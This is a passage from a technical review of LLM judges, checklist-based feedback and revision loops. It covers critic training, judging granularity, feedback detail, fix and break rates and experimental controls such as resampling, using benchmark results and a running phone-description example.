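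They therefore built pairs of critiques that differ only where a verdict was wrong. Suppose the critic judges the shop's 108-word reply against six requirements and gets five right, but says the reply has fewer than 100 words. That critique becomes the rejected one. The preferred critique keeps the five correct parts word for word and replaces the sixth with a correct verdict and explanation from another of the critic's attempts. If none of its ten attempts got that requirement right, they can't build the pair.

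Wen and colleagues compared the result with general models on 5,335 requirements from four test sets. The table shows each general model's results with the prompt that worked better for it, and the last column averages the F1 scores for met and violated requirements.

| Judge | Met, mean of four sets | Violated: EvalCritic | Violated: CFBench | Violated: TRACE | Violated: Multi-IF | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
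| IF-CRITIC (14B) | 0.938 | 0.806 | 0.785 | 0.739 | 0.844 | 0.866 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.929 | 0.744 | 0.794 | 0.704 | 0.898 | 0.857 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.918 | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.579 | 0.828 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.889 | 0.362 | 0.459 | 0.374 | 0.590 | 0.668 |

Qwen2.5-72B is almost as good as the others at recognising a met requirement, but its F1 for violations is below 0.5 on three of the four sets. IF-CRITIC easily outperforms it at a fifth of the size. IF-CRITIC also outperforms DeepSeek-R1, which generated IF-CRITIC's training data, so the filtering and preference training improved IF-CRITIC beyond the level of its teacher.

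IF-CRITIC's lead over Gemini-3-Pro is much less secure, because it depends on EvalCritic, a set that Wen and colleagues drew from their own collection of instructions. On the three outside sets, Gemini averages 0.871 and IF-CRITIC 0.865. Gemini's clearest advantage is on Multi-IF, where programs supplied the labels and could also have done the judging. Still, the result is useful, because IF-CRITIC is a 14B model that roughly matches a leading commercial one and costs far less to run.

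Tests with parts of the method removed show where the gain comes from. Training on unfiltered critiques lowered the average F1 by about 0.075, and leaving out only the counting step lowered it by 0.049. Skipping preference training lowered it by 0.046, a smaller drop than the 0.060 from using ordinary preference pairs, which compared whole critiques.

People also compared explanations for 300 requirements. IF-CRITIC's win rate against DeepSeek-R1 was 7.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate, and it was on a par with o4-mini.

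### All at once or one at a time

IF-CRITIC judges the whole checklist in one pass. Sending a separate request for each requirement uses more compute because the judge has to process the instruction and the draft every time.

For models that don't reason at length before they answer, judging each requirement separately usually improves accuracy. On EvalJudge, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 for violations rose from 48.5 when it judged all requirements at once to 65.5 when it judged them separately, with written reasoning in both cases. The cost of the run rose from $4.10 to $8.30. In RubricEval, judging separately raised GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 82.2% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 69.9% to 77.4%. The RubricEval comparison somewhat favors separate judging, though, because the benchmark keeps only items that caused disagreement when models judged whole checklists, and many of its labels come from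 models that judged the items separately.

Judging requirements separately also brings different judges' results closer together. Pan and colleagues had three models judge the same responses from Qwen2.5-7B. When the models judged all the requirements in one pass without reasoning, GPT-5.1 judged 55% of them met and GPT-4o judged 80% met. With separate judgments and reasoning, the three models' figures ranged from 62% to 74%.

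In Wen and colleagues' comparison, though, reasoning models judged a whole checklist at least as well as one requirement at a time. DeepSeek-R1's average F1 was 0.815 with the whole checklist and 0.796 with single requirements, and o4-mini's was 0.849 and 0.832. Gemini-3-Pro did equally well either way. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, did better with separate judgments, scoring 0.794 against 0.771. Wen and colleagues suggest that long reasoning lets a model use the checklist to work out how requirements relate to each other. In the shop's email, for example, a judge given the repair and refund questions together is less likely to treat them as alternatives. Their own critic also got worse by 0.028 when they trained it to judge requirements individually.

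With a reasoning model, judging all the requirements in one pass takes less compute than judging them separately and is apparently no less accurate. With other models, it makes sense to judge requirements separately, at least those that no program can check.

### What else is in the judge's context

In a revision loop, the judge may still have its earlier verdicts and the resulting repairs in its context when it reads the new draft. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested whether this history changes a judge's verdicts. They gave three open models math solutions that people had verified as correct, so any reported error was a false alarm. In one condition, the context contained a completed exchange in which the model had checked a solution to another problem and then been asked to repair it. In the control condition,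 the context contained an exchange of similar length that didn't involve checking.

With the history of checking and repair, false alarms fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points across all 15 combinations of model and prompt wording. But with the main wording, the models also caught slightly fewer real errors than with no history, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Mazaheri and Mazaheri concluded that the models had become less likely to report an error, with no detectable improvement in telling good solutions from bad ones.

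Leniency helped in this experiment. The researchers inspected 50 false alarms that one model raised without the history, and 41 were simply wrong, so that model had been too strict to begin with. A judge that already misses violations, as most do on checklists, would benefit less from leniency. The effect shrank to between 1.1 and 1.3 points when two of the models could reason before answering. It may also not generalize, since one model that the researchers had excluded during screening showed the opposite effect.

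The effect does not seem to come from a model going easy on its own work, because the solutions it reviewed were not its own. For two of the three models, it also made almost no difference whether the earlier checking and repair were labeled as the model's own or another model's.

Other material can make a judge stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the share of correct work that model reviewers wrongly rejected rose by 21 percentage points when they saw a record of the procedure behind the work. They still caught more than 99% of the errors, though the evidence of each error was always visible to them. Neither experiment used checklists for instructions, but judging each draft in a fresh context is a sensible precaution. Evaluations of a judge should also count false alarms and missed violations separately, because a stricter judge raises more false alarms and misses fewer violations.

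### Requirements met by degree

A yes-or-no verdict suits a requirement like "mention battery life" better than one like "be friendly". It can also hide progress. If the shop's description has a 20-word limit and a revision cuts it from 60 words to 23, both drafts fail, even though the second is much closer.

A judge can instead score each requirement from 0 to 1. Let s(j) be the score for requirement j out of k. Zhao and colleagues combine such scores in three ways:

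- thresholded rate = the share of requirements with s(j) ≥ τ, where τ is the score that counts as a pass
- average = (1/k) × the sum of s(j) over all requirements
- minimum = the lowest s(j)

A draft with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 meets 75% of its requirements if τ is 0.7, but only 25% if τ is 1. Its average score is 0.725 and its minimum is 0.2. Zhao and colleagues use the minimum to decide how well a draft satisfies the whole instruction, reasoning that one complete violation is a failure however good the rest is. The average is better for tracking small improvements, but it lets a good tone make up for a missing address.

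Graded scoring requires a judge that can recognise partly met requirements, and current models are bad at this. In *MCJudgeBench*, the F1 score was lowest by far for "partial". When people had labelled a requirement as partly met, most judges were more likely to call it "yes" than "partial". Only 33 of the 653 requirements had that label, so the exact scores are uncertain. But when a judge marks a partly met requirement as "yes", the reviser gets no feedback about what is missing.

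Binary labels are hard to apply to the same cases. Annotators for *IF-RewardBench* had to remove ambiguous comparisons, including some in which both responses violated a requirement but one did so less severely. Based on its results for requirements about style and social situation, the paper also suggests that yes-or-no verdicts may not suit them.

Splitting a checklist question into narrower ones removes some partial cases. For example, the question about the shop's returns address can become two, one about whether it is on a separate line and one about its position. For a word limit, the judge can give a measurement instead, since "23 words, needs 20" is more useful to the reviser than a score of 0.85. Friendliness can't be divided or measured like that, so the judge has to describe what is missing.

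## Writing the feedback and choosing its level of detail

Once the judge has a verdict on every requirement, the feedback writer can choose how much of that information to include. The feedback can range from a bare notice that the draft failed to a finished sentence for the reviser to copy in. The table shows the levels in between for the phone description from the opening example, which has 23 words instead of 20 and ends with "home" instead of "today".

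| The report adds | Wording for the phone description |
|---|---|
| A rejection | "That isn't right. Try again." |
| The number of violations | "The text violates two of the five requirements." |
| Which requirements | "The word count and the last word are wrong." |
| Where | "The length problem is in the text as a whole, the other at the end of the second sentence." |
| Measured value and target | "The text has 23 words and needs 20. It ends on 'home' and should end on 'today'." |
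| The reason | "The sentences have 10 and 13 words, three too many, and 'today' doesn't appear anywhere." |
| A suggested fix | "Replace the second sentence with 'Its battery life covers two full days, so order today.'" |
| What to preserve | "Keep the two sentences, the mention of battery life and the lack of exclamation marks." |

The feedback in the early rows narrows down which requirements failed. Five requirements can fail in 31 combinations (2⁵ − 1). Knowing that two have failed leaves 10 combinations, and naming the two leaves one. After that, further detail can help only with the repair. Repeating the target of 20 words is redundant because it is already in the instruction. The measured count of 23 words is more useful, particularly to a reviser that counts badly.

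More detail also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. A program can supply every level of detail up to the draft's measured values, but reasons and fixes usually come from a person or a model. Even in IF-CRITIC's filtered training data, explanations were wrong more often than verdicts.

When feedback supplies a complete replacement sentence, the reviser only has to copy it. That works for the shop, but an experiment that used such feedback would mostly test whether models can copy.

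### COLLIE's template

*COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for writing under constraints, contains an early example of an automatic report that gives measured values and targets. It uses a small formal grammar to express each requirement as a condition on a count or a position. For instance, "The last word is 'today'" becomes a condition on the word at position −1. A program checks this condition by extracting the word at that position and comparing it with the target.

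The program can then put both values into a template that restates the task with its targets and describes what the model produced. For the phone draft, the result would be roughly "Your task is to generate a text with exactly 20 words and the last word 'today'. However, you generate a text with 23 words and the last word 'home'." A language model can polish the wording. The method works only for requirements that a program can check.

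Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 three rounds of this feedback after its first attempt. Its success rate levelled off at 66%, about the same as with five independent attempts and no feedback. Correct measurements don't help much if the model can't control what is being measured, and some tasks stayed hard throughout, such as writing a sentence with an exact number of characters or with given words at given positions.

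The length reports in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* also list any missing required phrases and give the number of words to add or delete, so the reviser doesn't have to calculate it.

### Experiments in which detail helped

*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for removing factual errors from summaries that separates detection, criticism and revision. MiniCheck, a small checking model, compares each sentence with the source document and flags any it classifies as unsupported. For each flagged sentence, a critic identifies the faulty words, explains the error and suggests a fix. A refiner then uses all the critiques together to edit the summary, with instructions to change as little as possible.

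To test the value of detail, researchers trained one Llama 3 8B critic to give only the location of an error and another to add the reason and a fix. In both cases, a Llama 3 8B without this training did the revising. GPT-4 scored factual consistency from 1 to 5. On summaries from the TofuEval dataset, the score rose by 0.19 with location alone and by 0.39 with the full critique. On responses from UltraChat, it rose by 0.04 and 0.19. The reason and the fix always came together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. GPT-4 also generated the critics' training data, which may have made its scores too favorable.

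Critiques helped the stronger refiner less. In another condition, the refiner got no critique, only a general instruction to improve the consistency of any response that MiniCheck had flagged. On TofuEval, GPT-4 gained 0.47 without critiques and 0.53 with them, while the trained Llama 3 models gained 0.19 without them and 0.33 with them. On UltraChat, GPT-4 did slightly better without critiques (0.27 against 0.21).

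The results for UltraChat differ when responses are scored with MiniCheck. With GPT-4 revising, critiques raised the share of responses that passed MiniCheck by 22.8 points, compared with 5.5 points for the general instruction. On TofuEval the two gains were close, at 19.9 and 17.2 points. UltraChat responses average 227 words and TofuEval summaries 52, so GPT-4 may have been able to find errors without a critique only in the shorter texts. This explanation is uncertain because the two scoring methods disagree and MiniCheck was also used to choose which sentences to fix.

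Separating error detection from feedback writing mattered most for the small models. When the trained Llama 3 critic also had to decide whether a sentence was wrong, it almost always reported no error. It matched 1% of the errors that people had described, compared with 58% when MiniCheck flagged the sentences. GPT-4 matched 76% on its own and 61% with MiniCheck, where it could not correct MiniCheck's misses.

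*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) varied the contents of the report more finely. Models played 50 small text-adventure games, writing a plan of up to four commands for each. A program executed the plan, and if the plan failed, the model could try again, up to four calls in total.

| Feedback after an invalid command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved | Llama 3.1 8B solved |
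|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 28% | 16% |
| Location and rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| Location, rejected command and valid commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same information in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Almost all of the gain came from the list of valid commands. Whether the information was in prose or in a structured record made no clear difference to success. In a subset of 15 games, models that saw only the original error message, without the list, solved no more games with eight calls than with four.

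The location probably added little because the original message already gave the number of the failed command, but the valid commands were new information about the game. In one plan, the model tried to open a chest in the next room and probably couldn't have known that the chest was already open. The shop's instruction has no such hidden facts, so this result supports giving the reviser the information it lacks, which isn't always the same as giving it more detail.

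*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports the largest effect. Hall and Eiers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 65 questions about which actions a dialysis machine must take in a given situation. A solver, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, checked each answer against the machine's safety requirements. Claude had up to five chances to repair a rejected answer.

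| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final accuracy | Rejected first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| A general rejection | 58.5% | 10.0% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% | 97.1% |

The *counterexample* is a specific state of the machine that shows how the answer fails. If an answer leaves the alarm off when the requirements call for it, the solver can return a state with particular readings in which the alarm is on. *ExVerus* (2026) also uses counterexamples to repair proofs about programs, because a verifier's ordinary messages are often too coarse to show the root cause.

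This is the best evidence that detail matters, because the four conditions differed only in the feedback and had similar first-attempt accuracy (46% to 54%). But Claude ran at temperature 0, where a model tends to repeat its answer to the same prompt. Its extra attempts without feedback therefore helped very little, which exaggerates the advantage of feedback over retrying. The gap between 80.0% and 98.5% doesn't have this problem, but it amounts to only 12 questions, and a counterexample can reveal part of the right answer.

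### When a reliable verdict is enough

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They gave GPT-4 100 problems in each of four areas:

- In the Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched.
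- In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld was the same planning problem with the names disguised.

Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 rounds per problem and checked each solution with a program that was always right. The feedback was a bare rejection, the first error or every error. In the Game of 24, a typical error report gave the value of the proposed expression, "12 not 24"; in graph colouring, it named two connected points with the same colour. They also repeated the original question 15 or 25 times, with no history or feedback, and counted a problem as solved if any answer passed the check.

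| Problems solved | Single attempt | Bare rejection | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

In three of the four areas, the level of detail made hardly any difference, and 25 fresh attempts did better than any kind of feedback. Fresh attempts also take less compute than their number suggests, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier.

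Their conclusion fits the Blocksworld results poorly. GPT-4 solved 27 more problems when told the first error than when given a bare rejection, and 15 more than with 25 fresh attempts. Both differences are far too large to attribute to chance. An error report in Blocksworld identifies an action that can't be carried out and the condition it lacks, and GPT-4 could apparently use that information when the blocks had familiar names. In a later study of scheduling, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) also found bare rejections consistently worse than full feedback, although the first criticism alone worked about as well as the whole list.

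The reliability of the verdict mattered more than any of these differences. When GPT-4 replaced the program as judge, the loop's success rate in graph colouring fell to 2%, below the 16% for a single attempt. In a separate test of its judging, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Its criticisms referred to connections that didn't exist.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, make a stronger case for simply trying again, using newer models and separating the parts of a report more carefully. They used 167 difficult problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and gave Qwen3.6-27B four attempts at each after a failed proof. It solved 18 problems when the prompt included the failed proof and 40 when the prompt also included its error message. When the error message came from a different problem, it solved 26 or 27. So the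 content of the message mattered, although perhaps a third of the gain came from having any message at all.

But Qwen solved 45 problems when it started again with only an instruction to produce a correct proof. Seeing its failed proof had made Qwen do worse, partly because it often copied that proof, and the accurate error message did little more than offset this harm. Much of the message's benefit came from correcting one kind of mistake. Fifty of the failed proofs used syntax from an older version of Lean, and on those problems the message raised the number solved from 8 to 25, compared with an increase from 10 to 15 on the other 117. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model specialised in proofs, got no benefit from the error message.

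*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small coding models. Facts from running the program helped more than generic bullet points in the same format, but they didn't lead to more solved problems than fresh attempts did. In contrast, *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that feedback from a verifier beat independent restarts when models wrote lists of rules for acting in many situations. On random grids, verified coverage was about 14 percentage points higher with the feedback.

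### Which tasks favour each approach

A pass-or-fail signal provides most of the benefit of feedback when a fresh attempt has a reasonable chance of success and a program can check whether it succeeded. If each attempt meets every requirement with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Ten attempts give an 89% chance if p is 0.2 but less than 10% if p is 0.01. The phone description suits this approach because generating another 20 words takes very little compute and code can check all five requirements.

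Starting again works less well for a long report with 15 requirements, because it throws away everything the draft got right, and the new draft may fail in different places. If some of the requirements are about tone or relevance, a fallible judge has to assess them, and generating many drafts gives that judge more chances to pass a bad one. Naming the violations is likely to be more useful, especially when the reviser would struggle to find them itself.

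How closely the requirements are connected also matters. In graph colouring, changing one point to fix a clash can easily create another, so correctly reporting one clash does little to identify the right solution. The requirements in most instructions are less closely connected. Adding the missing returns address to the shop's email barely affects the apology, although it uses some of the word limit. A specific report should therefore help more with the email than it did with the puzzles, but this is an inference from how the tasks are built, since the puzzle experiments didn't test instructions of this kind.

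The effect of the feedback's source can also be mistaken for the effect of its level of detail. FeedbackEval, a code-repair benchmark described in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), compares test results, compiler messages, simulated human comments and a generic request to fix the code. These differ in accuracy, detail and the faults they can detect, so a better result for one wouldn't show that more detail is better.

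### Badly worded feedback

Vague advice leaves the reviser to redo the judge's work. If the shop requires a sympathetic tone, "be more sympathetic" adds little to the original instruction, but "the apology never mentions the faulty screen" gives the model something to change. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), which used AI to advise peer reviewers at a machine-learning conference, gives an example with a human reviser. One reviewer had objected only that a theorem relied on a strong assumption, and the AI advised explaining where the assumption would fail and how the authors might relax it.

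*FeedEval* (2026) tested the quality of feedback on essays by having small models use it to revise the essays. Feedback that the paper's own trained evaluator rated highly led to bigger improvements than feedback it rated poorly. Gains in organisation stayed small, however, apparently because the feedback's author had no detailed description of good organisation. When GPT-5.1 was the evaluator, the feedback it rated highly didn't consistently lead to better revisions, so a capable model can evidently approve of feedback that doesn't help the reviser.

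Even a message that gives the exact position of an error can mislead a reader who numbers the steps differently, and quoting the faulty text avoids this. In one of the games from Ray and Goyal, the plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork, and the error message was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." The program counted from zero, so command 1 was the attempt to open the chest. A reader who counts from one would change "go east", which was fine.

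Fixes tend to conflict when separate judges each write advice about their own requirement. For the phone description, one judge might suggest cutting three words from the second sentence and another might suggest adding "Order yours today." Each suggestion is sensible alone, but together they leave the text at its original 23 words and with three sentences. Whoever combines the reports has to resolve such conflicts before the reviser sees them. Wadhwa and colleagues send the refiner all the critiques at once so that it can make its edits fit together, and Gundawar and colleagues' system merges the comments of several checkers into one prompt.

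Listing every problem may not be the best way to get results. In the experiment by Stechly and colleagues, reporting every error never did better than reporting the first one. People seem to have trouble with long lists too. The peer reviewers were more likely to act on advice when they received fewer items, though reviews that attracted more advice may have differed in other ways. Even two requests can be too many for a model. The annotation guidelines in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) have a category for revisions that carry out only half of a request such as "Make it shorter and add a Spanish translation".

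If feedback reports one fault at a time, a draft with six independent violations needs at least six rounds. A better approach is to leave out violations that follow from another one. For example, if a summary is missing, the feedback doesn't also need to report that it fails the length requirement. It can also help to deal first with faults that block other checks. Gundawar and colleagues check a plan's format first, and pass the plan to the other checkers only if the program can read it.

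The most serious problem is that a fix can break something else. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five AI research agents feedback on long reports, each time asking for one piece of missing content. The agents added it in 90% to 94% of cases, but their revisions also worsened coverage of 23.5% to 38.6% of the criteria that the earlier draft had at least partly covered, depending on the agent. When the agents were simply asked to reflect on the report and revise it, coverage worsened for only 8.5% to 20.5% of these criteria, but overall coverage seldom improved.

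This is the reason to list the requirements a draft already meets. The phone report's instruction to keep two sentences rules out the easy but harmful fix of adding "Order yours today." However, none of these experiments isolates the effect of such a list, and Chen and colleagues found that neither extensive prompt changes nor a dedicated revising agent solved the problem. If a suggested fix is specific enough, the judge can test it before sending it by applying it to a copy of the draft and rerunning the whole checklist. For the phone description, a few lines of code would reject "Order yours today." and accept the ten-word replacement.

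## Testing whether the feedback improved the revision

A fair test of feedback has to track each requirement separately, because comparing average scores before and after revision doesn't show what the revision broke. It also has to compare the revised drafts with several alternatives, because the averages don't show how well the model would have done without the feedback.

### Counting repairs and new violations

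The *fix rate* is the share of violated requirements that a revision repairs. The *break rate* is the share of met requirements that it violates. Adding the sentence "Order yours today." to the phone description corrected the last word, left the word count wrong and violated the two-sentence requirement. The fix rate was one in two, the break rate was one in three, and the score stayed at 60%.

The same thing happened on a larger scale to Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 revise written descriptions of 15 old computer programs. To score the descriptions, they used 911 questions about what the programs do, which the reviser never saw, and checked whether a model could answer each one correctly from the description alone. The last of the seven revisions left the score at 88.5%:

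| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 785 | 21 |
| Wrong before revision | 21 | 84 |

Revision fixed 20% of the wrong answers (21 of 105) and broke only 2.6% of the right ones (21 of 806). The fixes and breaks cancelled out because there were nearly eight times as many right answers as wrong ones. Some of the 42 changes may be noise in the judging, since Opus also wrote the questions and judged the answers.

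If a is the share of requirements met before revision, f the fix rate and b the break rate, then:

change in the share met = (1 − a) × f − a × b

So a revision improves the score only if f is greater than b × a/(1 − a). Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this threshold rises quickly as drafts improve. When drafts already meet 75% of requirements, the fix rate has to be more than three times the break rate. At 95%, it has to be more than 19 times the break rate, so if the reviser breaks more than one in 19 met requirements, the score falls even if it repairs every violation. A revision loop that helps a weak model can therefore harm a strong one.

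Breaking requirements that the draft already met lowers the score even more when a revision must meet every requirement to count as a success. Suppose a draft violates one of ten requirements, and the reviser always fixes that violation but has a 5% chance of breaking each of the other nine. If the breaks are independent, only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the revisions meet all ten.

If the fix rate f and the break rate b stay constant, repeated revision moves the share met towards f/(f + b). For 13 of the programs in the experiment by Erata and colleagues, the first revision had a fix rate of 63.4% and a break rate of 5.2%, which gives a limit of 92.4%. The score after all seven revisions was 93.2%. The close match is partly luck, because both rates fell over the revisions. Still, a loop can stall well short of 100% while making repairs, because new breaks offset them.

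Experimenters have to record each item's result before and after revision, because they can't calculate the two rates from totals alone. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich notes that this could mean anything from no repairs and eight breaks to nine repairs and 17 breaks.

### What to compare the revision with

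Even a high fix rate doesn't show that the feedback caused the repairs. Each comparison below removes a different rival explanation.

| Comparison | What the model gets | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | nothing, but the judge grades the original draft again | the judge is inconsistent |
| Revision without feedback | its draft and a request to check and improve it | a second look was enough |
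| Fresh attempts at equal cost | the instruction alone, several times | more attempts were enough |
| Generic feedback | its draft and a notice that it fails | knowing that it had failed was enough |
| Wrong requirements | its draft and a report that names requirements it already meets | any specific-looking report would do |

The no-revision comparison is useful because a model judge can report progress where there is none. The hypothetical judge from the section on judging catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of met requirements. Suppose it grades the same draft twice, with independent errors, and the draft violates two of ten requirements. On average it will report 0.86 repairs and 0.86 new violations, for an apparent fix rate of 54% and a break rate of 10%. Real judges repeat many of their errors, so the effect should be smaller. But it becomes biased toward apparent improvement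 if the experiment revises only the drafts that the judge rejected, because some of those had nothing wrong with them and would pass a second grading without revision.

Having the model revise without feedback shows which problems it can find on its own. If asking it to "check your draft against the instruction" improves the revision as much as a full report does, the report added nothing useful.

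Comparing revisions with fresh attempts, known as the *resampling control*, changes the conclusion more often than any other comparison. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three small coding models 378 programming tasks and up to eight retries after a failure. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
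| Fresh attempts | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and generic notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |

Feedback from the tests appears to help the smallest model when compared with a single attempt, raising its score by 12.2 points, but the model scores 6.1 points lower than it does with fresh attempts. Verma also could not distinguish any advantage of the test results over the generic notice from chance. The likely cause is copying, since the models produced a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries after seeing their failed one, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh.

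A result against generic feedback can't stand in for the resampling control. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) found that specific feedback beat a plain "incorrect, try again" by 9.6 to 26.5 points when four models translated sentences into formal logic. That is good evidence that the content mattered, but a generic retry may itself be worse than starting again. The numbers in *Falsification, Not Exposure* show how both can be true. Its three small models had already failed each of 290 cases eight times, and then got four more tries under each condition:

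| What the model saw | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from running it | 26 |
| Only the original task | 26 |

The experiment made these comparisons with McNemar's test, which is suited to running the same tasks under two conditions and ignores tasks with the same outcome under both. Fresh attempts solved 25 cases that attempts given only the failed program did not, and the reverse happened in seven. If the two conditions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

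Matching the compute used for revision and for fresh drafts takes some care. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model: one draft, three critiques and three rewrites. A fair comparison is to sample seven independent attempts and return the most common answer. With compute measured in tokens, Self-Refine did worse than repeated sampling for models of 1.5B to 7B parameters. Phone descriptions have no most common answer, so a judge has to pick the best of the fresh drafts. That judge should have the same information as the one that decides when the revision loop stops.

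Repairs and fresh attempts should also use the same temperature. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that three stronger models did at least as well with repair as with fresh attempts, while an 8B model did worse with repair. This suggests the results from small coding models won't hold for all models. However, the repairs ran at temperature 0 and the fresh attempts at 0.8, so feedback wasn't the only difference.

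### Feedback that names the wrong requirements

Besides having different content, a requirement-level report is longer than a generic notice, looks more authoritative, and may prompt a more thorough rewrite. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) separates the effects of form and content with a placebo that keeps the layout of the feedback but either removes the details of the error or assigns each error to the wrong task. Li and Li used the same idea when they gave a model the error message from a different proof.

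For the phone description, a misdirected report might list the number of sentences and the missing battery life as faults, though both are fine. The experimenter should choose these false complaints deliberately. If two drafts each violate two of the same five requirements at random, a report borrowed from one will include at least one real fault in the other 70% of the time. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) had a similar problem with its placebo, a failed command from elsewhere. The command was a variant of the same correct answer and shared most of its text.

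If accurate feedback beats only wrong feedback, the gap may exist because the wrong feedback made the revision worse. An experiment also needs a condition with a generic notice to show whether accurate feedback helps or wrong feedback hurts.

### A worked example from Meeseeks

In the Meeseeks benchmark, a model gets feedback on which requirements it missed and can try again. GPT-4o fully satisfied 31.2% of tasks on the first turn and 53.1% by the third. Some of that gain could have come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback.

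If every task were equally hard, GPT-4o would have a 31.2% chance on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in three independent attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.312)³ = 1 − 0.688³ ≈ 67.4%

That is 14 points better than the result with feedback. For all 11 models Wang and colleagues tested, the same calculation gives a higher figure than the one measured. For example, it gives 92.7% for o3-mini at its high setting, compared with the measured 78.1%.

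But tasks aren't equally hard. Retrying helps most on tasks of middling difficulty. It adds little where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. All of these mixtures have the same first-turn rate of 31.2%:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in three |
|---|---|
| 31.2% on every task | 67.4% |
| 50% on half the tasks, 12.4% on the rest | 60.1% |
| 60% on half the tasks, 2.4% on the rest | 50.3% |
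| 100% on 31.2% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 31.2% |

The measured 53.1% falls in the middle of this range. With the second mixture, fresh attempts would score seven points higher than revisions made with feedback, while with the third they would score almost three points lower. We can't tell from the first-turn average which mixture is closest to the truth, and the main Meeseeks results don't include fresh attempts. Running GPT-4o three times on each task without feedback would show whether the feedback helped more than fresh attempts.

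### The conditions set by Kamoi and colleagues

Kamoi and colleagues included a checklist for experimenters in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* because of problems like this. They argue that papers often fail to distinguish three questions that each need their own experiment.

| Question | What the experiment needs |
|---|---|
| Can a model correct its best first draft by itself? | the same model throughout, no outside information and a strong opening prompt |
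| Can it do so with outside help? | a strong opening prompt, with the outside help also used for the first draft as far as possible |
| Is the final text better than other methods would produce? | strong rival methods at a comparable cost |

Researchers should state which question each experiment addresses and avoid using the correct answers. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the accuracy of the feedback directly, which would help distinguish failures of judging from failures of revision. Researchers who report negative results have obligations too, such as giving the self-correction method a strong prompt.

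Kamoi and colleagues, who insist on the best possible first draft, extend Huang and colleagues' complaint about the word-list task to *Self-Refine*'s mathematics, coding and dialogue tasks. They found weak opening prompts there too, and some of the worked examples for the first draft had the wrong labels. An improvement on such a draft may only show that the later prompts were better.

They object to using correct answers in the loop because a real user doesn't have them, and because a loop that revises only wrong answers can't damage right ones, so its break rate is zero by design. With correct answers in the loop, GPT-4's score on the 200 mathematics problems rose from 191 to 195. Reitich observes that this rise must consist of four repairs and no breaks, so it doesn't show what the model would do if it revised a correct answer.

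The objection doesn't apply to a word counter, because the shop can run one on any draft. A loop that stops when the count reaches 20 is therefore realistic. The survey treats code interpreters the same way, since there is no easy way to use them before a draft exists. But if the loop uses human labels for tone to decide which drafts to revise, the experiment has the flaw Kamoi and colleagues describe.

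By these standards, the survey found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself on general tasks. It found that self-correction worked only with reliable outside feedback, after training on large amounts of correction data, or on a few tasks where checking an answer is much easier than writing one. One such task is naming politicians born in New York, because the model can check each name separately. This suggests that checklists could help, though splitting a list of names is simpler than judging one text against several requirements.

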